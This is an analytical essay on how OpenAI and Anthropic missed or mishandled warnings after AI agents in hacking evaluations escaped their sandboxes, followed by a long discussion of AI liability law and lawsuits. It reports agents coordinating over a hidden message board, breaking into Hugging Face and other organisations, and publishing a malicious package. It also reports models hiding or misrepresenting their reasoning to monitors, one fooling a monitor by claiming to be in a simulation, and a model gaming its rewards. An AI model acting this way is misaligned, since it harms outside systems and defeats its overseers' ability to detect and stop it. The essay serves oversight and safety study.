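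On June 27 the information reached people whose job was to respond. They knew that the agents were sending each other messages and using the software service to reach other parts of the network, but they still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A security responder who traces strange traffic to the company's own hacking test may well consider the matter resolved. Nobody handed the case to someone who studies how models behave, who might have found that explanation more alarming than the traffic.

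The failure on July 5 is harder to excuse, because the leaders handling a serious compromise of the same service did not know about the message board that one group of responders had identified eight days earlier. Staff repaired the software but did not address the agents' behaviour. Evaluations resumed two days later, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

When OpenAI called Hugging Face on July 17, the problem was more that nobody had connected the incident to the observations from May and June than that a warning had been lost. The people who made the call apparently had no reason to suspect OpenAI's own models. If the earlier observations had circulated, someone might have asked whether those models were involved.

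In the earlier example, a warning that had to pass through five teams had a 59% chance of arriving. Three such warnings, if independent, would all fail only about 7% of the time (0.41³). Although the odds are invented and people study this case because everything failed, three failures in six weeks suggest a shared cause. OpenAI's explanation is plausible. It says the agents' behaviour didn't fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it took expertise from several teams. Vaughan describes the same problem as structural secrecy.

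OpenAI's own test results contained a useful clue. ExploitGym says some of its tasks may be impossible, and before the breach OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, a connection OpenAI made only afterwards.

This was mainly a coordination failure, made worse by a lack of knowledge about what agents do when they get stuck. It is uncertain whether a conflict of interest also played a part. Nothing OpenAI has published shows a manager keeping the evaluations going to protect a launch. But OpenAI wrote the account of its own staff's decisions, with lawyers involved and legal claims possible, and the company would look better if its staff seemed confused rather than indifferent. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, independently reviewed the models' behaviour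 but not the staff's.

OpenAI's own judgement also varies slightly. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post on the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have".

Once investigators understood what had happened, the company moved quickly. It started to contain the agents on July 20. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement and said that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. Finding every copy of the models took longer. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but they later identified another version and shut it down on July 29.

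OpenAI handled another warning from the same period much better. The company's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. Employees using the model could see what it did, which may have made the problem harder to overlook than odd traffic in a test environment. The post appeared on July 20, the day investigators connected the other agents to Hugging Face.

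### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

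On August 31, Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had watched some risky evaluations in real time but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

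This failure differs from the one at OpenAI. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that an employee saw these intrusions and failed to pass on a warning. The company did not know about them, though it could have found out by monitoring the tests. The two organisations also failed to coordinate, since neither made sure that the environment was sealed. Anthropic now asks partners to verify that it is sealed before every evaluation.

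Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Its first search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to read more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

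In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. An agent's attempt to stop is a warning too, and a live monitor could have passed it to a person. The runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so that person would have had time to intervene.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and too willing to risk harm to complete a task. Leaders acting on the first explanation would fix the network settings but miss the changes to training that the second also requires. Anthropic says it relied too much on what the models wrote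 about their beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

Warnings did exist in another part of Anthropic's work, and some led the company to halt that work. In February staff noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, and the company discarded three days of training. By spring Anthropic was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and overhauled its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and put them back into use only after fixing them.

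Other warnings reached people who let the work continue, as in OpenAI's decision on June 27. At Anthropic, automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why. If the reviewers were clearing a long queue, whoever decided how fast the company should produce new tasks is partly responsible. The coordination failure then begins to look like a conflict of interest, even if no reviewer wanted to cut corners.

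### Disagreements between staff and leaders

In the autumn, staff at both companies complained about risks that their leaders already knew about. The Financial Times reported that the pledges companies made in September to pace AI development had surprised employees. Surprise alone is weak evidence of a safety problem. Anthropic noted at the end of August that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing, so its staff may have been surprised more by the timing or details than by the aim. But staff have to carry out such pledges, and if they first hear of them when the public does, their leaders have missed a chance to find out what would get in the way. This would be a mild coordination failure, in which leaders didn't pass information down to staff.

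More than two dozen anonymous sources made more serious complaints to Axios in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the companies had found their unreleased models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies permanently. Some employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and feared they would put profit first.

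The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have heard these warnings and say they accept much of the argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September the head of alignment at Anthropic wrote that the pace was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

Part of the disagreement comes from a lack of knowledge, so better communication won't settle it. According to Mills, researchers have not found a technical way to control the most advanced models, and insiders disagree about whether they can.

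The evidence is weaker for the accusation about profit, which concerns a conflict of interest. The employees told Mills what they feared executives would do, which is different from a record of executives overruling a specific warning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees are unnamed and that Axios did not print a response from executives to this charge. In more general replies, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

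Still, people who work with the models every day are well placed to notice if their leaders are playing down a risk, and they may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Two dozen people are too many to ignore, but readers can't tell from the article how many of their colleagues agree.

Keeping dangerous models inside the companies would make internal warnings more important. Customers, journalists and independent researchers may notice if a public model misbehaves, but nearly everyone in a position to notice an internal model misbehaving works for the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and only a few people at OpenAI used it.

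### Shorter routes from alarm to shutdown

OpenAI's fixes closely match the handoffs it missed. It is adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The protocol will list the behaviours staff must escalate, name the teams that must join the response, and specify who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. The listed behaviours include unauthorised coordination between agents, which the internal team saw in May.

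OpenAI's monitors now also page researchers and security staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On June 27 the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop, whereas the new rule makes pausing the default. This change needed no new technology and is probably the most valuable of the repairs.

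The power to pause a run is useful only if the run stops. OpenAI announced a system for this on November 9, in a post called *Control Room*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, Control Room denies permission, and the model produces nothing more for it. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

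A model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop, because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already covered research on the most advanced models when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside the system. A gap of this kind let one version escape the July shutdown.

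Some evidence suggests that the new monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitors. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test, because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at spotting the same kinds of behaviour.

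The September incident that led OpenAI to pause training is better evidence. OpenAI's monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later. In July, about eight days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and the alert that exposed it.

If an alert takes 15 minutes, the responder uses the full 30 minutes to decide, and Control Room takes 35 seconds, OpenAI could now stop a model's attack in about 46 minutes. In July the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. The new process would have been fast enough then, provided that the monitors detected the problem and the responders followed the rule, but future models may need much less time.

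All these results come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alarms. False alarms matter because staff who get too many will start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed real alarms, though possibly for a different reason.

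Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It tested several monitors on its own incidents and found that the new live ones reliably caught the behaviour. But another type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written persuasively that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, also an AI model, accepted this and concluded that no real harm was occurring.

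This is a serious weakness, because both companies monitor their models partly by reading their written reasoning. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for their monitors. One part of OpenAI's monitoring doesn't depend on written reasoning and instead uses probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. It is unclear how well these probes would work against a model that conceals its reasoning.

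The repairs mostly address coordination, by bringing an alarm to the right person sooner and letting that person stop the work. They do less about a conflict of interest, because the company still decides how sensitive the monitors are, who may approve a restart and what conditions the restart has to meet. After the September incident, OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with its models cut off from the internet, a sensible condition that the company set for itself.

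### What the public record leaves out

Nearly all this evidence comes from two companies that published accounts of their own failures. Suppose Corvid and a rival each have ten serious incidents in a year. Corvid's monitors find eight, and it publishes all eight. The rival finds two and publishes one. Corvid looks eight times as dangerous, although both had the same number of incidents and Corvid found more of its own. A third company might publish only one incident because it had only one, and an outsider could not tell it apart from the rival.

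Critics should not rank companies by how many incidents they disclose. Disclosure can help other companies. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had described one. If the public punishes only the companies that disclose incidents, others will learn to look less carefully. But disclosure doesn't excuse the failure it describes, and it isn't always entirely voluntary. Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

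The same selection happens with warnings inside a company. A warning that fails may lead to a breach and a long public report, while one that works often leads to a cancelled test that nobody outside hears about. OpenAI's pause on the long-running model and Anthropic's three discarded days of training show that some warnings get through, but not what share do.

To measure that share, companies would have to log every serious warning, including those that led nowhere. Each entry would give the date someone first noticed the problem, the date the warning reached a person who could stop the work, and that person's decision and reasons. The log would also help separate the causes. If 40 of Corvid's 100 warnings never reach anyone with authority, it has a coordination problem. If 95 arrive and executives dismiss 40 that later prove correct, the company should look for a conflict of interest or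 a lack of knowledge, and the recorded reasons would help show which.

A log omits problems nobody noticed, so companies could also stage false incidents without telling the responders. The organisers know how many they have planted, so they can count how many the staff miss and time the response to the rest. Airlines and hospitals rehearse emergencies for similar reasons. Drill results would allow a fairer comparison between companies than published incidents do, as long as the companies didn't choose easy drills or leave out bad results.

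Comparing two searches of the same records can give a rough estimate of how many real incidents remain hidden. One of Anthropic's searches found three incidents, and the other found those three plus one more. A standard formula for estimating wild animal populations puts the total at four (3 × 4 ÷ 3), which would suggest that Anthropic has found every incident. This is mild reassurance at most, because the numbers are very small and the formula assumes that the searches are independent. Anthropic used AI models to read the transcripts both times, so both searches could have missed an incident that such a model tends to misread.

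Reviewers cannot learn people's motives from logs and drills alone, so they also need to talk to the people involved. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the Axios article by saying that Americans deserve to hear directly from the employees who are raising the alarm. METR's agreement with Anthropic partly meets this need by giving METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In a similar review at OpenAI, reviewers could ask the team that saw the message board in May whom they told, and ask the on-call staff why they let the run continue in June.

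## How far legal liability makes companies safer

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can make an AI company more careful because an accident would cost it money. It can also help people find out what happened. Once a court lets a lawsuit go forward, the lawyer suing the company can demand its messages and test records and question its staff under oath, all without the company's agreement. METR, by contrast, can question Anthropic's employees only because Anthropic agreed to it.

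### How damages change a safety decision

Suppose an imaginary company, Corvid, sells an agent that manages customers' bank accounts. Each year there is a 3% chance of a mistake that costs customers $100 million. A monitor costing $1 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the loss) would fall from $3 million a year to $1 million, so the monitor would prevent more harm than it costs. But if customers bear the loss, Corvid saves $1 million a year by going without the monitor. If Corvid has to compensate them, spending that $1 million saves it $2 million a year in expected damages.

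The law can make Corvid pay in two ways. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm its agent causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) shows that both rules lead to the same precautions in a simple model. Corvid buys the monitor under negligence too, because with the monitor it owes nothing if the agent makes a mistake.

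The choice of rule matters more when Corvid decides whether to sell the agent at all. Suppose the agent brings in $1.5 million a year and has no other benefit. Under negligence, Corvid pays only for the monitor and makes $500,000, so it sells the agent. But the monitor and the remaining harm together cost $2 million, more than the agent is worth. Under strict liability, Corvid would have to pay for both, so it would withdraw the agent.

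Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court can't easily see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. In an AI company, it might be how carefully an on-call engineer reads an alert, or whether anyone forwards it to the right team. To find the company negligent, a court has to identify the lapse and judge it unreasonable. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm regardless, so it has a reason to improve its internal coordination even where no outsider could say exactly what went wrong.

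American law mostly uses negligence and reserves strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability lies between the two. The seller of a defective product may have to pay even if nobody can show it was careless, although courts often ask whether a safer design was practical. Much of the current litigation is therefore about whether a chatbot is a product.

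### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell gave four conditions for choosing between liability and regulation.

1. Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than officials do, because each company can choose its own precautions.
2. It works worse when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause.
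3. It works worse when a company may escape a lawsuit, for example because victims can't tell who harmed them.
4. It is often cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect companies that would never have had one.

The first condition favours liability for AI, but only if the developer knows what its own agents are doing. A developer can't weigh a risk it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its break-ins.

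Legal liability gives companies less reason to be careful when the people they harm don't sue. Researchers who studied New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a malpractice claim. Those patients knew which hospital had treated them, but the victim of an AI agent may not know that an AI was involved. Even OpenAI did not at first connect the Hugging Face breach with its own models.

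Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator who can't see each company's risks will set a standard that is too low for the most dangerous companies. Liability gives those companies a reason to do more than the standard requires, while the standard sets a minimum for companies that expect to escape paying damages.

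### A company that can't pay

The condition about ability to pay causes the most trouble for advanced AI. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident costing $100,000 the same as one costing $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. His larger example was an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant and could cause billions of dollars in losses, but has only $100 million to lose. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof.

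Suppose an AI company has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. The company is worth $1 trillion, which is the most it can lose.

| Who decides | Yearly gain from the precaution | Takes it for $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 0.1% × $5 trillion = $5 billion | Yes |
| Company that expects courts to hold it liable every time | 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion | No |
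| Company that expects courts to hold it liable half the time | Half of $1 billion = $0.5 billion | No |

A finance director who is not reckless and adds up the company's costs correctly will still reject a precaution that is worth two and a half times its price to the public. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $2 trillion to lose, or $4 trillion if it expected to escape liability half the time.

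These figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule works better here, as Shavell also found. If a court would treat the precaution as the proper standard of care, a company that takes it escapes liability completely. It then avoids the whole 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion, so it just breaks even. But this works only if the company is sure that a court would accept the precaution as sufficient, and AI safety experts don't yet agree on which precautions are.

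Being judgment-proof also changes which precautions a company prefers. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* finds that such companies may favour measures that make an accident less likely over measures that make it smaller. Suppose an accident has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and a faster shutdown system would reduce the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion without making the accident less likely. Society would gain $6 billion a year on average, but the company would gain nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. Systems such as OpenAI's Control Room are worth building for the smaller incidents they contain, but liability gives a company no extra reason to make them good enough for the largest ones.

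A company might also try to avoid liability by moving its riskiest work to a contractor with few assets. This is a reasonable worry for AI, where outside firms already build some of the dangerous tests. When the US Congress was raising liability for oil spills in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez disaster, Shell and other companies announced that they would send less oil to America in their own ships. But *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that the oil industry as a whole contracted out less after liability rose. A contractor with few assets has little reason to be careful, and its mistakes can cost the company that hired it more than the arrangement saves.

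### Charging for near misses

A court can't collect $5 trillion from a company after a catastrophe, but smaller accidents often come from the same faults and leave the company able to pay damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in those cases, large enough to account for the risk that a catastrophe could have happened instead. He also proposes applying strict liability to advanced AI and requiring companies to carry insurance.

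In the example above, the expected harm is $10 billion a year (0.2% × $5 trillion), but the company faces only $2 billion of it (0.2% × $1 trillion). Weil wants to charge it the missing $8 billion. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a near miss that injures someone who can sue. Punitive damages of $80 billion per near miss would then cost the company $8 billion a year on average. If the precaution halves the chance of near misses as well as catastrophes, it saves the company $4 billion in punitive damages and $1 billion in ordinary damages. The company now gains $5 billion from the precaution, the same as society does, so it takes it.

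Weil's proposal is elegant, but an $80 billion punitive award would be hard to defend in court. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and $80 billion would be 800 times compensation of $100 million. The Court does let judges consider potential harm as well as actual harm, which helps Weil's case, but a plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that there had been a 0.2% chance of $5 trillion in harm. Researchers disagree about such numbers by factors of a hundred or more. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so their legislatures would probably have to change the law.

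The calculation also assumes that near misses and catastrophes have the same causes. A company that owes $80 billion for each near miss will concentrate on preventing near misses, perhaps by blocking the few tricks its agents have used so far, and may do little about a more capable agent that behaves well until it can do serious damage. The company would also have a very strong reason to hide near misses, so Weil's proposal needs someone outside the company who can find them.

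### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance can make a company pay for a catastrophe before it happens. If the company had to insure against the full $5 trillion at a fair price, the premium would be $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so spending $2 billion on it would save the company $5 billion in premiums.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but weakens the incentive when they can't. An insurer that can't tell whether a company took a precaution charges the same premium either way. The company then saves nothing by taking it and, because it is insured, no longer worries about losing its own $1 trillion. An insurer can check that a shutdown system exists, but would find it much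 harder to check whether staff take alerts seriously.

Governments could instead require a company to have a minimum amount of assets before it may build advanced models. Shavell calls such a rule undiscriminating, because it excludes small companies that would have been careful and could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. In AI, it would also limit the building of advanced models to the few richest developers.

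Insurance is limited in practice because nobody sells $5 trillion of cover. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, hold less than $1 trillion of capital in total. The American nuclear industry had a smaller version of this problem in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor's operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors contribute too, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress decides how to handle any costs above it.

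*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes something similar for AI catastrophes. Only the developer would be liable. It would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. According to the paper, bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, so a legal cap need not favor the industry. If the cap were set well above what the company could pay by itself and were backed by insurance, the company would bear more of the risk than it does now.

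The answer depends entirely on the size of the cap. If Congress copied the nuclear figure of $16 billion, the precaution in the example would save the company $16 million a year (0.1% × $16 billion), compared with $1 billion without a cap. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a cap on liability doesn't limit the actual harm. A cap high enough to help would be at least $2 trillion in this example, which is more than insurers could cover. Making only the developer liable also has a drawback, because a business that gave a model access to a power grid wouldn't have to pay for any resulting harm.

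*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect ordinary policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but that insurers are adding more exclusions as losses mount. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, issued wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That would pay for several lawsuits over individual deaths, but less than a third of a $1 billion disaster.

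### Lawsuits over chatbots

The lawsuits that have progressed furthest concern conversations with chatbots. In October 2024, a mother in Florida filed the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son talked with one of its chatbots for months and then killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go forward, including claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether they were at fault.

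Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 other cases, over the Raines' opposition, so that one court could manage them together. The Superior Court of California's order also paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to the group, but did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

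The later cases test how far responsibility extends.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | ChatGPT helped the gunman or failed to recognise the threat | ChatGPT is not a product, and OpenAI is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information |
| School shooting in British Columbia, 2026 | OpenAI should have warned the authorities | A chatbot company does not have a psychotherapist's duty to report threats |
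| Death of Bowen Wan, 2026 | ChatGPT planned how she would come off her epilepsy medicine | The case is heartbreaking, but the model she used has been discontinued |

Field (2026) reports OpenAI's response in the Florida cases in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The families then amended their claims, and Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI asked the court again to dismiss them on November 25. If courts accept that a chatbot isn't a product, plaintiffs can still allege negligence, but they will have to show that OpenAI was careless, not only that the design was unsafe.

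Besides awarding money, courts can order a company to take specific steps, and can sometimes do so quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs within days.

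Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change products. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. Journalists and legislators were also pressing both companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in many of these cases, from its consumer app in February 2026, ten days after the order that paused the cases about it.

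### States, agents and new laws

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the main allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Consumer-protection law is useful here because a state can usually act against a misleading claim without proving that it caused a particular death.

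*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these suits cite OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face incident as evidence that its agents can commit computer crimes against their users' intentions. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested the agents. The states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. These are allegations, and OpenAI's admission that the breach happened doesn't settle whether it broke any consumer law. But if the claim about the pledge succeeds, it will give a public promise about safety some of the legal force that it lacks under self-governance, and companies could respond by keeping such promises or by making fewer of them.

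Some new laws make it easier for victims to sue. A California statute in force since January 2026 bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously, which matters for agents that leave their sandboxes. The European Union has revised its product-liability rules to cover software, including AI, in products sold after December 9, 2026. But in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have helped victims prove that an AI provider was at fault.

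Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people injured by them sue the developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish how those models work.

There is a respectable argument for limiting the liability of companies that comply with regulation in this way. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes and that the fear of a mistaken verdict discourages useful products. If a regulator sets a standard in advance, meeting it should sometimes reduce a company's liability or even replace it. But the company then has little reason to do more than the standard requires. Limiting liability is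 therefore reasonable only if the standard is good, and a duty to publish information is a much weaker standard than a duty to be safe.

### What liability does inside a company

The discussion so far has treated the company as a single decision-maker. But the company pays damages from a central budget, often years later, so the team that caused the harm doesn't bear them. Liability can change an engineer's choice only if someone connects that choice to the damages the company might pay.

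Anaesthesia is the most encouraging example. In the 1980s American anaesthetists faced very high malpractice premiums, and their professional society began studying claims that insurers had closed. It found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, new devices that measured oxygen in the blood spread rapidly, and deaths and premiums fell. The devices might have spread anyway, but the lawsuits produced records of failures from many hospitals, and the high premiums gave the profession a reason to study them.

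Liability can give safety staff at an AI company similar help. A researcher who warns that an agent behaves strangely may lose an argument with a product director who has a launch date. If the legal department adds that the same behaviour could cost $500 million in court, the warning also describes a financial risk that the chief financial officer understands. This helps counter conflicts of interest because it changes what executives want. *Catastrophic Liability* also cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

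The same legal department can also make staff afraid to write things down. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position and disable the airbags, a defect that caused 124 deaths. An internal presentation had advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports. GM's own investigation, published in 2014, found that some employees took no notes in safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. The risk of liability did lead outside lawyers to warn GM's legal staff that a jury might award punitive damages over the airbags, but the warning didn't reach the general counsel, who learned of the defect only in early 2014.

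AI companies have some reason to imitate this silence. The Wan family's lawyers are using OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, as evidence against it. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI made copyright a firm limit but let users override its guidance on medical advice, so it knew how to build the protection the Wans' daughter needed. The lawyers would have had less evidence against a company that had published nothing.

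Knowing about a danger can be as legally risky for a company as disclosing it. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a wrongful death case against OpenAI while similar state cases proceeded. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his explanation that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about. This could discourage companies from testing for risks. The law limits that incentive to some extent, because a company can also be negligent about dangers it should have known of, and a jury may punish deliberate ignorance more harshly than an honest mistake. But a company that skips a test still avoids creating a document that could be used against it in court.

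In the British Columbia case, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting and considered telling the police, but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold. OpenAI argues that it shouldn't have a therapist's duty to warn (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The argument is self-interested, but there is some evidence that such duties can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to report threats had increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because therapists avoided dangerous patients or patients stopped confiding in them. This is one study, and a chatbot company can't avoid difficult customers as easily as a therapist can, but it could respond to such a duty by scanning fewer conversations.

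Aviation has tried to separate learning from blame. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause, and federal law bars lawyers from using its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims can still sue and collect their own evidence. A similar arrangement would suit AI incidents well, since it would protect reports while leaving companies liable for damages.

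It is harder to say whether liability makes people safer overall. The best data come from medicine, and the results conflict. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue. These patients received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by cost, than patients who could sue, and their health was no worse. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits mainly leads doctors to do unnecessary work. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after several states capped malpractice damages. Liability probably deters some carelessness, but an AI company could also respond defensively, as some doctors do, by adding warnings and refusals that help it in court but don't make anyone safer.

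### Which harms liability can deter

Liability should work best for harms that are common enough for a company to expect, small enough for it to pay for, and easy enough to trace back to it.

| Harm | Can the company pay? | Will victims sue and win? | Likely deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury of a chatbot user | Yes | Many sue, but have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm | Fairly strong, if courts let the claims succeed |
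| Agent breaks into another company | Usually | Yes, if somebody traces the attack | Moderate, and stronger where companies must report incidents |
| Small losses for millions of people | Yes | Seldom alone, though a state or a class action can sue for them | Depends mostly on the states |
| Criminal uses a model for a large attack | Perhaps not | Uncertain, since the criminal is also to blame | Weak |
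| Catastrophe costing trillions | No | Perhaps nobody would be left to sue | Very weak |

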